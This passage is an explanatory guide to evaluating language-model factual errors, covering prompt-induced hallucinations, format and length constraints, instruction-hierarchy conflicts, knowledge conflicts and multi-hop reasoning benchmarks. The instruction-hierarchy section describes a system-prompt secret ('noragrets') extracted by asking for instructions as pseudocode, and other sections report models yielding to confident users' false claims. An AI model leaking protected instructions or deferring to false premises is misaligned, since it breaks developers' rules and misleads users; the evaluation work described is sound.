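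The label "lack of knowledge" (HK⁻) is also too strong. It covers any fact the model fails to give in six short answers, including the kind of fact that models tested on WikiProfile had stored but could recall only with thinking. An HK⁻ label is therefore a reason to run the storage test. An evaluator who skips that test may add a search system or new training text when the model only needed to think before answering.

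### Later versions of the test

The altered prompts in WACK are rather artificial. For *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts closer to real requests and had people confirm that they sounded neutral. With these prompts, the same three models got 4 to 5% of the known questions from TriviaQA wrong, and 7 to 11% of those from Natural Questions. These rates are close to those for the "Truthful" prompt, as one would expect if both mostly reflect the background rate.

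The facts the model got wrong varied with the prompt. When the researchers compared one model's errors under two prompts, the errors common to both made up only 29 to 47% of the total. An evaluator who wants to know whether a prompt is safe therefore has to test that prompt on the model that will use it.

An evaluator also can't rely on hesitant answers to find these errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examines cases in which the model has the knowledge to answer correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty under the altered prompt. HACK found such cases in all three models and found that general methods for reducing hallucinations worked especially poorly on them.

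All the WACK and HACK figures come from 2024 models with seven to nine billion weights. Larger 2025 models appear to be less affected by harmless rewording, judging by the WikiProfile results.

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models about false or controversial claims, introducing each with phrases that ranged from "Could it be true that" to "I firmly believe that". Ten of the models were significantly worse at rejecting the claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%. The other seven, including all three Claude models tested, showed no significant effect. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of the 17.

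*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) tests four small open models on four types of question built from the same underlying facts. The models usually detected premises that contradicted each other more easily than a single plausible but false premise. This remained true when the prompt included a warning that the question might contain errors, or an instruction to reason step by step.

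### Grading the fact and the rule separately

An instruction can cause a factual error without containing anything false. To detect this, an evaluator has to grade each reply twice, once for the fact and once for the rule. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly without a length limit. With a limit of 20 words, the replies come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Obeys the limit | Breaks the limit |
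|---|---|---|
| Fact right | 66 | 17 |
| Fact wrong | 16 | 1 |

The limit lowered factual accuracy from 95% to 83%. The score would be 82% on a benchmark that grades only whether the model follows the rule, and 66% on one that also requires factual accuracy. Readers couldn't detect the 12-point drop in accuracy from either score.

**Length.** Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) with ones that asked for short answers, such as "Answer the question briefly". They used several wordings of each so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrase. With the short-answer prompts, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

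Many of their questions came from satirical news. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the elections. A good reply must reject the premise, which takes more words than naming a country. The result is therefore strong evidence that brevity makes it harder for models to correct a user, but weak evidence that it makes them worse at recalling facts. A test of recall needs questions whose right and wrong answers are equally short, like "Daegu" and "Seoul".

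The same instruction can also change one model's replies much more than another's. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a request for brief answers shortened large models' replies by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' replies by only 15%. If the large models then lose more accuracy, the reason may be that they followed the instruction more closely. Evaluators should therefore report the length of the replies.

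Scores based on the share of supported claims can also mislead because, as with FActScore, writing less can raise the score. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 questions in which one-sentence answers scored 0.179 higher than detailed ones for faithfulness to the supplied text, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored 0.110 higher. However, the instruction worked by changing the length, so the adjustment may remove part of the real effect. Grading only the fact that the question asked for avoids both problems.

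**Format.** Asking for a format such as JSON can make a model's answers worse in two ways. The request itself may distract the model, or software that enforces the format may block tokens the model would otherwise write. Studies disagree about which matters more. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models and four commercial ones. They found that the request alone caused most of the drop in performance in the open models, while most of the recent commercial models lost little or nothing.

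*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three open models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the effect varies so much between models, the evaluator should test the prompt with no format, with the format requested, and with the format enforced. The same source traces a suspiciously low early score for the Qwen model to thinking that had been cut short, so it is also worth checking that the replies are complete.

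A format can also leave a model no room to work out its answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tests GPT-4o-mini on hard math problems. The model solved 60% when it could reason freely, 51% in a light JSON mode (a difference that could be chance) and 34% under detailed JSON instructions. It solved 10% when it had to reply by filling in the inputs to a program function. It wrote those inputs without any reasoning, so the 10% result mostly reflects the loss of written steps rather than the use of JSON.

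These experiments mostly test reasoning and writing, not recall. But thinking helps models recall facts, so a format that prevents thinking could plausibly also cause factual errors. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model think first, or by letting it answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format. Evaluators can use the same fixes as a test. If the answer changes from "Seoul" to "Daegu" when the model answers first and formats afterwards, the format was part of the cause.

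**Required fields.** Sometimes a format requires information that the model doesn't have. Le Jeune and colleagues found that models tended to invent a value when a request left out one that a software tool needed. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) cites a similar finding by Iwanowski and Gahbler that models forced to list the objects in an image in a fixed structure may add objects that aren't there. The natural test is to allow "unknown" as a value and see whether the model stops inventing answers.

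### Several instructions at once

Real prompts often contain many rules, and the evaluator needs to find which of them matter. Suppose a prompt asks the *Parasite* question and requires the answer to be in French, in JSON, no longer than 20 words and without the word "Korea". The model answers 20 times under each version (again with invented numbers):

| Rules in the prompt | "Daegu" out of 20 |
|---|---|
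| None | 19 |
| All four | 8 |
| All except French | 9 |
| All except JSON | 17 |
| All except the length limit | 18 |
| All except the forbidden word | 8 |
| JSON only | 19 |
| Length limit only | 18 |

Removing either the JSON rule or the length limit nearly restores the model's accuracy, but neither rule lowers accuracy on its own. The error apparently occurs only when both are present, perhaps because the JSON uses up words that the model would have used to get from the film to its director. A prompt with just these two rules would test that explanation. An evaluator who only added rules one at a time would have found them all harmless, and one who only removed rules might have blamed whichever they removed first.

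Adding a constraint to a prompt can cause a model to fail even if its original answer already met that constraint. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), the researchers took tasks that models had solved, found constraints that the successful answers already satisfied, and added those constraints to the prompt. Performance fell significantly. This is a very clean test because the added constraints did not rule out the original, correct answers.

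Other changes to a prompt affect compliance with some rules more than others. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that adding only a persona to prompts with one to three fixed rules reduced compliance mainly with rules that competed with playing the role. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that thinking made five Qwen3 models consistently worse at repeating a prompt exactly, but not at meeting a word count. Neither study measured factual accuracy, but their results suggest that switching thinking on to fix a recall failure could cause the model to break one of the other rules. This is another reason to keep the two grades separate.

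### When instructions conflict

Some prompts contain conflicting instructions. A developer's system prompt might tell the model to say "I don't know" when unsure, while the user writes "just give me a city". If the model then guesses "Seoul", it has followed the wrong instruction and made a factual error.

Developers usually want models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks earlier conversation and the output of software tools. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, define the instructions that a model should obey. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of all instructions in the prompt and $\ell_i$ is the rank of the source of instruction $i$, the *active* instructions are

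$$\mathcal{A}=\mathcal{I}\setminus\{\,i : \text{some } j\in\mathcal{I} \text{ conflicts with } i \text{ and } \ell_j\succ\ell_i\,\}.$$

In other words, an instruction drops out if it conflicts with one from a higher-ranking source. A model can go wrong at three points, shown here with the "I don't know" example:

- **Identification.** The model's thinking never mentions the developer's instruction.
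- **Conflict resolution.** The thinking mentions both instructions but wrongly gives priority to the user's.
- **Realization.** The thinking correctly concludes that the model should say it doesn't know, but the reply is still "Seoul".

To find out how often each happens, the researchers took test items in which a system prompt conflicts with a later user message. They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges from other conversations between the system prompt and that message. Each length had 541 items about rules such as word counts and 1,860 about safety, such as protecting a secret code. A program checked whether each reply obeyed the system prompt. A judge model then reviewed the failures and discarded those where the program's verdict was unfair. For the rest, it read the reasoning trace and answered yes-or-no questions about it. A fixed rule turned the answers into one of the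 three labels.

They compared Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures generally became more common as conversations got longer, especially for rules about the form of the reply. With no inserted exchanges, Qwen's failures on these rules were mostly wrong resolutions. In longer conversations, its thinking more often left out the system prompt's rule. On safety items, Qwen mostly gave priority to the wrong instruction, while Claude's failures were mostly failures of realization.

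One realization failure involved the secret code "noragrets". The user asked for the system prompt's instructions as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). The model's thinking included a note that the reply must not contain the code, but the pseudocode contained it.

The effect of distance is the strongest part of the study because the conflicting instructions stay the same and only the material between them changes. In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user's last message asked for a French version. Gemma obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time with one exchange inserted between the two instructions, and never with eight. When the researchers asked directly whether the user's request conflicted with an earlier instruction, Gemma almost always answered correctly, so it could still find the rule but did not apply it unprompted.

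The three labels are less certain. They assume that the written trace reflects how the model reached its reply, but Kariyappa and Suh treat the trace as fallible evidence. The counting rule is also inconsistent with the paper's definitions, because it puts a trace that mentions both instructions but misses the conflict between them under identification, while the definitions make it a resolution failure. The split between identification and resolution is therefore less reliable than the split between those two and realization.

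As an independent check, the researchers had the model review its own draft against the system prompt and rewrite it if necessary. Across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, this removed 81 to 99% of the failures on rules about the form of the reply. A warning given before the model answers is a more specific test, because it can supply an overlooked rule or settle a conflict but can't correct a slip in the final wording. After such warnings, a larger share of the remaining failures were these wording slips, labeled "realization", as expected if the labels are broadly right.

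### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

When supplied text conflicts with what a model has learned, it may be unclear which answer is the error. The PRISM paper by Wu and colleagues gives an example in which the prompt contains a passage that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Paris, followed by a question about where he was born. Qwen3-4B's thinking includes both the passage's answer and the correct one, Ulm, along with the possibility that the user is testing the model. It ends with a plan to answer from the passage and mention Ulm as well.

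PRISM presents this as a case of missing knowledge, but "Ulm" appears in the model's thinking trace, so the model had the fact and retrieved it. More training on Einstein's biography would therefore be the wrong fix. If the trace is a fair guide, the model also detected the conflict and selected which source to follow.

It isn't clear that the choice was wrong, because the right answer depends on what the user wants. A teacher who sets a reading exercise wants "Paris". A company whose manual describes a product that changed after the model's training also wants the model to follow the text, because it supplied the manual to override the model's memory. But someone who pastes in a web page without knowing that it contains a mistake wants "Ulm". The definition by Liu and colleagues includes a policy $P$ for settling such conflicts between sources, but the prompt in the Einstein case doesn't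 state one.

An evaluator can remove the ambiguity by asking the question in three ways:

| Question after the passage | "Paris" | "Ulm" |
|---|---|---|
| According to the passage, where was Einstein born? | Correct | Memory overrode the text |
| Where was Einstein really born? The passage may contain errors. | The text overrode memory | Correct |
| Where was Einstein born? | Depends on the user's intent | Depends on the user's intent |

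If the model answers the first two questions correctly, it can use either source when told to. Its answer to the third then shows which source it uses by default, which a developer can change with one sentence in the system prompt. If the model still answers "Paris" to the second question but answers "Ulm" without the passage, the passage has caused a real error.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tests eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, using instructions like these and documents that contain a false answer. When told to answer only from the document, the models followed it 95 to 99% of the time. Since they can set their own knowledge aside on request, a failure to do so would be worth investigating. In a contrasting condition, the prompt asks for the model's own knowledge and warns that the document may be wrong.

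The best reply to the ambiguous question is probably that the passage gives Einstein's birthplace as Paris, but he was born in Ulm. A grader that checks for a single city may mark this reply wrong whether the expected answer is Paris or Ulm, so the results should have a separate column for replies that point out the conflict.

Wu and colleagues suggest that weak knowledge makes a model easier to mislead. An evaluator could test this by inserting the same kind of false sentence into prompts about facts that the model recalls every time and prompts about facts that it recalls only with thinking. The wording should be identical apart from the names. If the model follows the false sentence far more often in the second group, its weaker memory of those facts makes it easier to mislead.

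### Is a broken format rule a hallucination?

Researchers disagree about whether failing to follow an instruction counts as a hallucination. Wu and colleagues count it, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. An instruction is part of the input, so a reply that ignores it is unfaithful to the input, much like a summary that contradicts its source. The HalluLens definition of an intrinsic hallucination could cover such a reply. The causes can also overlap, since a model that loses track of a rule in a long conversation might lose track of a fact there too. The practical effect can be similar as well, since a reply in plain prose is as useless as a false one to a program that expects JSON.

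The argument against counting a broken instruction as a hallucination is that a hallucination has to assert something. Simhi and colleagues define hallucinations as factually incorrect outputs, and Liu and colleagues require at least one false claim. A reply that uses a forbidden comma, or that is written in English instead of French, can still be entirely true. Some cases are borderline, such as a reply labelled "a summary in exactly 50 words" that runs to 80. It breaks the instruction and also makes a false claim about its own length, so it counts under either definition.

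The narrower definition is more useful for diagnosis. Under the broad one, a true answer to PRISM's almond question counts as a hallucination if it contains a comma. A developer who saw only the combined rate might try to improve the model's knowledge when the only error was in punctuation. The choice of definition also affects comparisons between models. Without the instruction-following class, Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro on PRISM grows from 0.4 points to 2.2, and Gemini 3 Pro falls from second place to third.

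## Testing whether the model can combine facts it knows

Suppose a model is asked where the director of *Parasite* was born and wrongly answers "Seoul", even though it can recall who directed the film and where he was born, and nothing in the prompt is misleading. The error probably comes from the step that joins the two facts. An evaluator can test that step by asking for each fact alone, using *probe questions*, or by writing both facts into the prompt, so that the model only has to combine them.

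### Both tests on the *Parasite* question

The probe questions are "Who directed the 2019 film *Parasite*?" and "In which city was Bong Joon Ho born?" Each needs its own conversation, because the model's answer to one would help it answer later questions. The settings should match those used for the original question. If thinking is on for the probe questions but off for the original, a difference in results may only show that thinking helps recall.

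In the facts-supplied test, the prompt states that Bong Joon Ho directed *Parasite* and that he was born in Daegu, then asks the original question. A model could still answer this from memory, so a second version should use an invented film and director.

| Probe questions | Whole question | Whole question, facts supplied | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Wrong | Right | The model knows both facts but fails to join them from memory |
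| Both right | Wrong | Wrong | It fails to join them even when it can read them, or another part of the prompt interferes |
| One wrong | Wrong | Right | One fact is missing, false or not recalled |
| One wrong | Wrong | Wrong | There is more than one problem |
| One wrong | Right | Right | The model used a shortcut or guessed, or the probe question is bad |

The three models that Detkov and colleagues tested on film directors' birth years fit the first row, because they failed only when they had to combine the facts from memory. The obvious fix is to let such a model reason before it answers.

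An evaluator can also supply one link at a time to find where a longer chain fails. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* does this with an extended version of the question about Belgrade's airport. The longest version starts from Albert Einstein's birth city, and GPT-6 Astra answered it correctly 20% of the time without thinking. Accuracy was 62% when the prompt named the city, Ulm, 70% when it named the river, the Danube, and 100% when it named Belgrade. Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, so the drop from 62% to 20% probably came from the extra step rather than a missing fact.

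### TrapQA: two similar scientists and one decisive fact

Hu and colleagues applied both tests to the same questions in their benchmark, TrapQA. They collected Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names before comparing the profiles, and kept the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both people, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

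One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. The probe questions ask whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. In the facts-supplied version, the prompt also contains profiles of both men.

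| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Errors when both probe answers were right | Share of names-only errors with both probe answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0% | 2.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0% | 2.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0% | 6.3% | 53% |
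| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 6.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0% | 7.9% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 19.0% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 34.5% | 55% |

The second-to-last column is a better measure than the last of how often a model fails to use what it knows. Gemini has the highest figures in the last column largely because it answered both probe questions correctly for at least 97% of the pairs, which left few other pairs for it to get wrong. Gemini also wrote the questions, which may have lowered its error rates.

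A larger problem is that a model can answer a yes-or-no probe question correctly by luck. If it knows one of the two facts and guesses the other, it will guess right about as often as wrong, and each time it guesses right it will appear to have known both facts. With low thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got exactly one probe answer right for 667 pairs, so up to about 640 of the 2,233 pairs it seemed to know could include a lucky guess. If it did as badly on those 640 pairs as on the 667, they would account for about 60% of the errors it made despite seeming to know both facts. By the same calculation, luck could explain all such errors for Claude with high thinking, but only about a quarter for Gemini.

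This calculation is pessimistic because some wrong probe answers come from false beliefs, not guesses. It still seems likely that models sometimes fail to use facts they know, but TrapQA probably overstates how often. A better estimate would come from asking each probe question several times in an open form, such as "Which Nobel Prizes, if any, did Edward Witten receive?"

The errors might also come from the word "never". Judging by the published counts of probe answers, every question is about something that the correct scientist did not do and the other did. But difficulty with negation can't be the whole explanation, because the models made almost no errors on the same negative sentence when the profiles were supplied.

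### Everyday choices

The second part of TrapQA contains 500 questions about everyday choices, modeled on a well-known puzzle: should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away? Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. In one question, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the model must decide whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning, 36.4%. Hu and colleagues don't use probe questions here. They assume the prompt contains or implies everything a model needs, which is reasonable for a car wash but less certain for some of the more technical situations.

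Some of the errors may be disagreements about the right answer, because such puzzles are hard to write. GPT generated the questions, Claude checked them and the researchers removed weak ones by hand. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked similar puzzles more strictly, requiring at least four of five human raters to agree on the answer. Of 141 candidates, 41 failed this or another check.

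### The frequency account and its main assumption

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error by what was common in the training text. In their model, the prompt $z$ activates *keys*, which are features such as "50 meters" or "car wash". Each key leads to a *task*, such as choosing transport by distance or checking whether the plan will work. A key $k$ and a task $t$ together form a path to an answer, and the model's answer is a weighted mixture of the paths:

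$$P(y\mid z)=\sum_{k,t}P(k,t\mid z)\,P(y\mid z;k,t).$$

Let $\pi^*$ be how common the right path $(k^*,t^*)$ was in training, and $c^*$ the probability with which it leads to the right answer $y^*$. Let $\pi_s$ and $c_s$ be the same quantities for the shortcut $(k_s,t_s)$, which leads to the wrong answer $y_s$. The main result is

$$\frac{P(y_s\mid z)}{P(y^*\mid z)}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*}\cdot\frac{c_s}{c^*}\;\gtrsim\;1.$$

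The odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly the product of two ratios: how much more common the shortcut was in training, and how much more confidently it leads to its answer. If the shortcut was ten times as common and both paths lead to their answers with equal confidence, the wrong answer is about ten times as likely as the right one.

After reading a prompt, the model should weight each path by how common it was in training and how well it fits the prompt. Hu and colleagues assume that both paths fit the prompt equally well, so the second factor cancels and only the training frequencies remain. The final "$\gtrsim 1$" follows because they call a path a shortcut only if it was more common in training than the other path, and they assume the model is at least as confident when it follows the shortcut.

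Taken literally, the assumption can't be right, because a model would have to choose the same scientist whether the description said "received the Nobel Prize" or "never received" it. TrapQA's results also count against it as a general rule, since adding the profiles to the prompt cut DeepSeek's error rate from 37% to 3%. Hu and colleagues present the assumption as a simplification and offer a weaker version. If the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any path by at most $B$, the shortcut still dominates when it was more than $B^2$ times as common in training as the competing path. This version is more plausible but hard to test without knowing $B$ or the training frequencies, neither of which the researchers measured.

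They checked whether models simply prefer the more famous scientist, and found the opposite. GPT-5.2 with high thinking made errors on 8.2% of the questions where the wrong candidate was more famous, compared with 13.5% of the others. They conclude that the harmful associations are specific, such as between a person and a prize. That may be true, but the result for fame, the only frequency-like measure they tested, does not support the theory.

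Li and colleagues asked seven open models whether to walk or drive to a car wash at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is nearby. For both destinations, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way. But at any given distance, the models favored driving more for the car wash than for the coffee shop, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 log-odds depending on the model. This multiplies the odds of driving by about 7 to 24,000.

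The prompt does shift the odds, often by a lot. But for six of the seven models, the shift was too small to overcome the tendency to choose walking for short distances, and their answers didn't switch to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. This fits the weaker version of the theory quite well. It doesn't show that the tendency comes from word frequencies in the training text, which would require changing the text and retraining the models.

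### Right answers for the wrong reason

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose driving to the car wash, but Li and colleagues found that it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away. Someone who asked only the car-wash question would have concluded that the model understood that the car has to be at the car wash.

They therefore built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. If $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the more demanding option when it is necessary, and $p_R$ how often it does so when it isn't, then

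$$S=p_A-p_R$$

measures whether the model responds to the constraint. A model that always says "drive" has $p_A=1$ but $S=0$.

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the ten models when the constraint applied, but came fourth when Li and colleagues counted both versions. The human scores are slightly inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which questions to keep. Models still did worst when an object had to be present, as at the car wash, choosing correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint.

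### Two-step questions without thinking

Press and colleagues described the *compositionality gap* in 2022, when they found that GPT-3 models often failed to combine facts that they could recall separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it in newer models. As a share, it is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{both steps right, whole question wrong}}{\text{both steps right}}.$$

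On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion weights. Thinking narrowed the gap but didn't remove it. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation.

Early results also varied greatly with the kind of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. One of their examples asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, where the intermediate answer is her birth year. Models succeeded about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

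Experiments with invented facts suggest that a model needs practice using a fact as the second step of a question. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had learned in extra training, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a similar pattern in a small transformer trained from scratch. It answered new two-step questions if training had included other two-step questions that used the same second fact. It failed if that fact had appeared only on its own, because its later layers had not learned to look up anything from the first step's answer. Running the same layers twice largely fixed this, because the second pass could process that answer like an ordinary input.

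The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 do much better than earlier ones. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-step questions correctly, against 3.9% for GPT-4, though no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Chaining facts seems to be harder than recalling several at once. Claude Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers 86% of the time, but only 7% of the time could it also name the chemical element whose atomic number was the sum.

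In the later test, GPT-6 Astra could combine facts over up to roughly four or five steps when some of the facts were fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post suggests that Astra benefits from a looped design, which would fit the small-transformer result, but nobody has tested this by comparing models that differ only in whether they are looped.

Small models still often fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion weights on 20 two-step chains. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but completed only 11 or 12 of the chains on the first wording. When they failed, they typically gave the middle answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that the model completed the first step and stopped.

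A small model that can't think before answering may fail even when the prompt contains the facts it needs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that gives three people's birth years and says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of one of the other three, models with eight billion parameters were right at most about half the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

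### Making the tests harder to fool

**Probe questions can give too much help.** "In which city was Bong Joon Ho born?" includes a name that the model must find on its own to answer the original question. This is unavoidable, but it means a right answer shows only that the model can recall the birthplace when given the name.

Longer chains make the problem worse. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) splits 967 four-step questions into single steps. One question starts from the author of the play *Candida*, and its last step is "In Ireland, which political party was founded 35 years before 1968?" This step reveals the results of all the earlier ones. It is also multiple choice, so a model that guesses has a one-in-four chance of being right.

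Models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only about 60% of the whole questions right without step-by-step reasoning, even when they had answered all four steps correctly. Reasoning raised that figure by 22 points. When the models had answered three of the steps wrong, reasoning added nothing, which is good evidence that it can't replace missing facts.

To rule out lucky or unreliable recall, *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) required a model to give each fact consistently in several wordings and to answer each probe question. The first requirement removed 15 to 44% of the cases that would have passed on the probe questions alone. Some failures still remained. Among three small models with almost equally reliable recall, one failed 0% of two-fact comparisons, another failed 12% and the third failed 47%. Each figure rests on at most 25 questions, but the difference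 between the first and the last is too large to be chance.

**When a prompt contains only the two necessary facts, the model doesn't have to work out which facts matter.** In real use, it often has to pick them out from a lot of other text. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models that search for documents to answer scientific questions. On average, 87.3% of the wrong answers came after the search had found the evidence for the final answer. An evaluator can test whether a model picks out the right facts by adding irrelevant ones, such as the birthplaces of five other directors, and seeing whether accuracy falls.

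In the car wash question, choosing is nearly the whole task. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with several different prompts, 20 times each. The model never answered the plain question correctly. Its accuracy was 30% when the prompt added details such as the car's model and where it was parked, and 85% when the model had to state its situation and task before answering. But Jo didn't include a version in which walking was right, so the second prompt may have just made the model more likely to say "drive". When Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models, only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved $S$, and only slightly.

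**A right answer may come from a shortcut.** Without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 answered both probe questions correctly for only 62% of the scientist pairs it got right. Many of its other right answers were probably guesses between two names. A model may also go straight from a film to a fact about its director, without first identifying the director. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside a small Llama model as it correctly gave the birth years of films' directors, and in nearly every case they found no sign of the director's name. Their method could have missed it, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a right answer means the model took both steps.

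The best way to guard against a suspected shortcut is to include questions it would get wrong. For example, a model asked where a film's director was born might answer "Seoul" for every Korean film. It would be right about *Oldboy*, whose director, Park Chan-wook, was born in Seoul, but wrong about *Parasite*, whose director, Bong Joon-ho, was born in Daegu. Only a model that gets both right has shown that its answer depends on the director.

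## Finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, an evaluator can see which director it identified. Suppose a model answers the *Parasite* question by writing that Park Chan-wook directed the film, that Park was born in Seoul, and that the answer is therefore "Seoul". The second statement is true and the conclusion follows from the first two, so the only wrong step is the first. More training on Bong Joon Ho's biography would not help this model, even though it gave the wrong birthplace.

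Two procedures use the trace to test where an error began. In *isolation replay*, the evaluator finds the first false step and asks the same model about it in a standalone question ("Who directed *Parasite*?"). In *stage replacement*, the evaluator replaces the faulty part of the trace with a correct one and lets the model continue from there. These procedures are similar to probe questions and the facts-supplied test, but they start from a mistake the model has already made.

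### Choosing the step

A trace can contain false statements that do no harm because the model corrects them later. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that when a trace for a math problem contained at least one detected failure, thinking models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for models without trained thinking. Judges in *InT* (2026) are therefore instructed to count a mistake as critical only if it disrupts the reasoning and the model never corrects or disputes it.

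*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step that looks wrong may be a consequence of an earlier one. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning errors, describes a trace in which a model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1. The model then gets three more remainders wrong and multiplies the results together. Correcting only the last line would leave the wrong remainders in place.

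People do not always agree on where the first error occurs. Two members of the survey team independently labeled 48 traces and placed the first error at the same step in 41. The traces were already divided into steps, and agreement would probably be lower if each person had to divide them.

Models have become much better at finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, report scores on several kinds of simple problem. GPT-4 found the first wrong step 44% of the time in multistep arithmetic and 35% of the time in word sorting. For o3, a 2025 reasoning model, the scores were 91% and 64%. Newer models have replaced both, but the gap between tasks is a good reason to check any judge model against human judgments on the kind of trace it will grade. It may also help to show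 the judge one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, so that a wrong ending can't influence its verdict on an earlier step. One of the prompts in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) does this for physics solutions.

### Asking the step again on its own

The main study of isolation replay is *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind TrapQA. They gave 2,500 math problems to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, graded the answers. In each wrong answer, it identified the earliest false sentence that affected the later reasoning and classified it as either a conflict with something stated earlier or a factual error. It rewrote each factual error as a standalone question, which the researchers put to the small model.

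They repeated the analysis of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's traces with a second judge:

| Outcome, as a share of all problems | Judged by Qwen3-235B-A22B | Judged by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| False step conflicts with earlier text | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| Factual error, wrong again in isolation | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Factual error, right in isolation | 22.8% | 21.0% |

The last row accounts for 68% of the wrong answers with the first judge, which the researchers round to "nearly 70%", and 59% with the second. The similar percentages are reassuring, but the two judges may still have chosen different steps.

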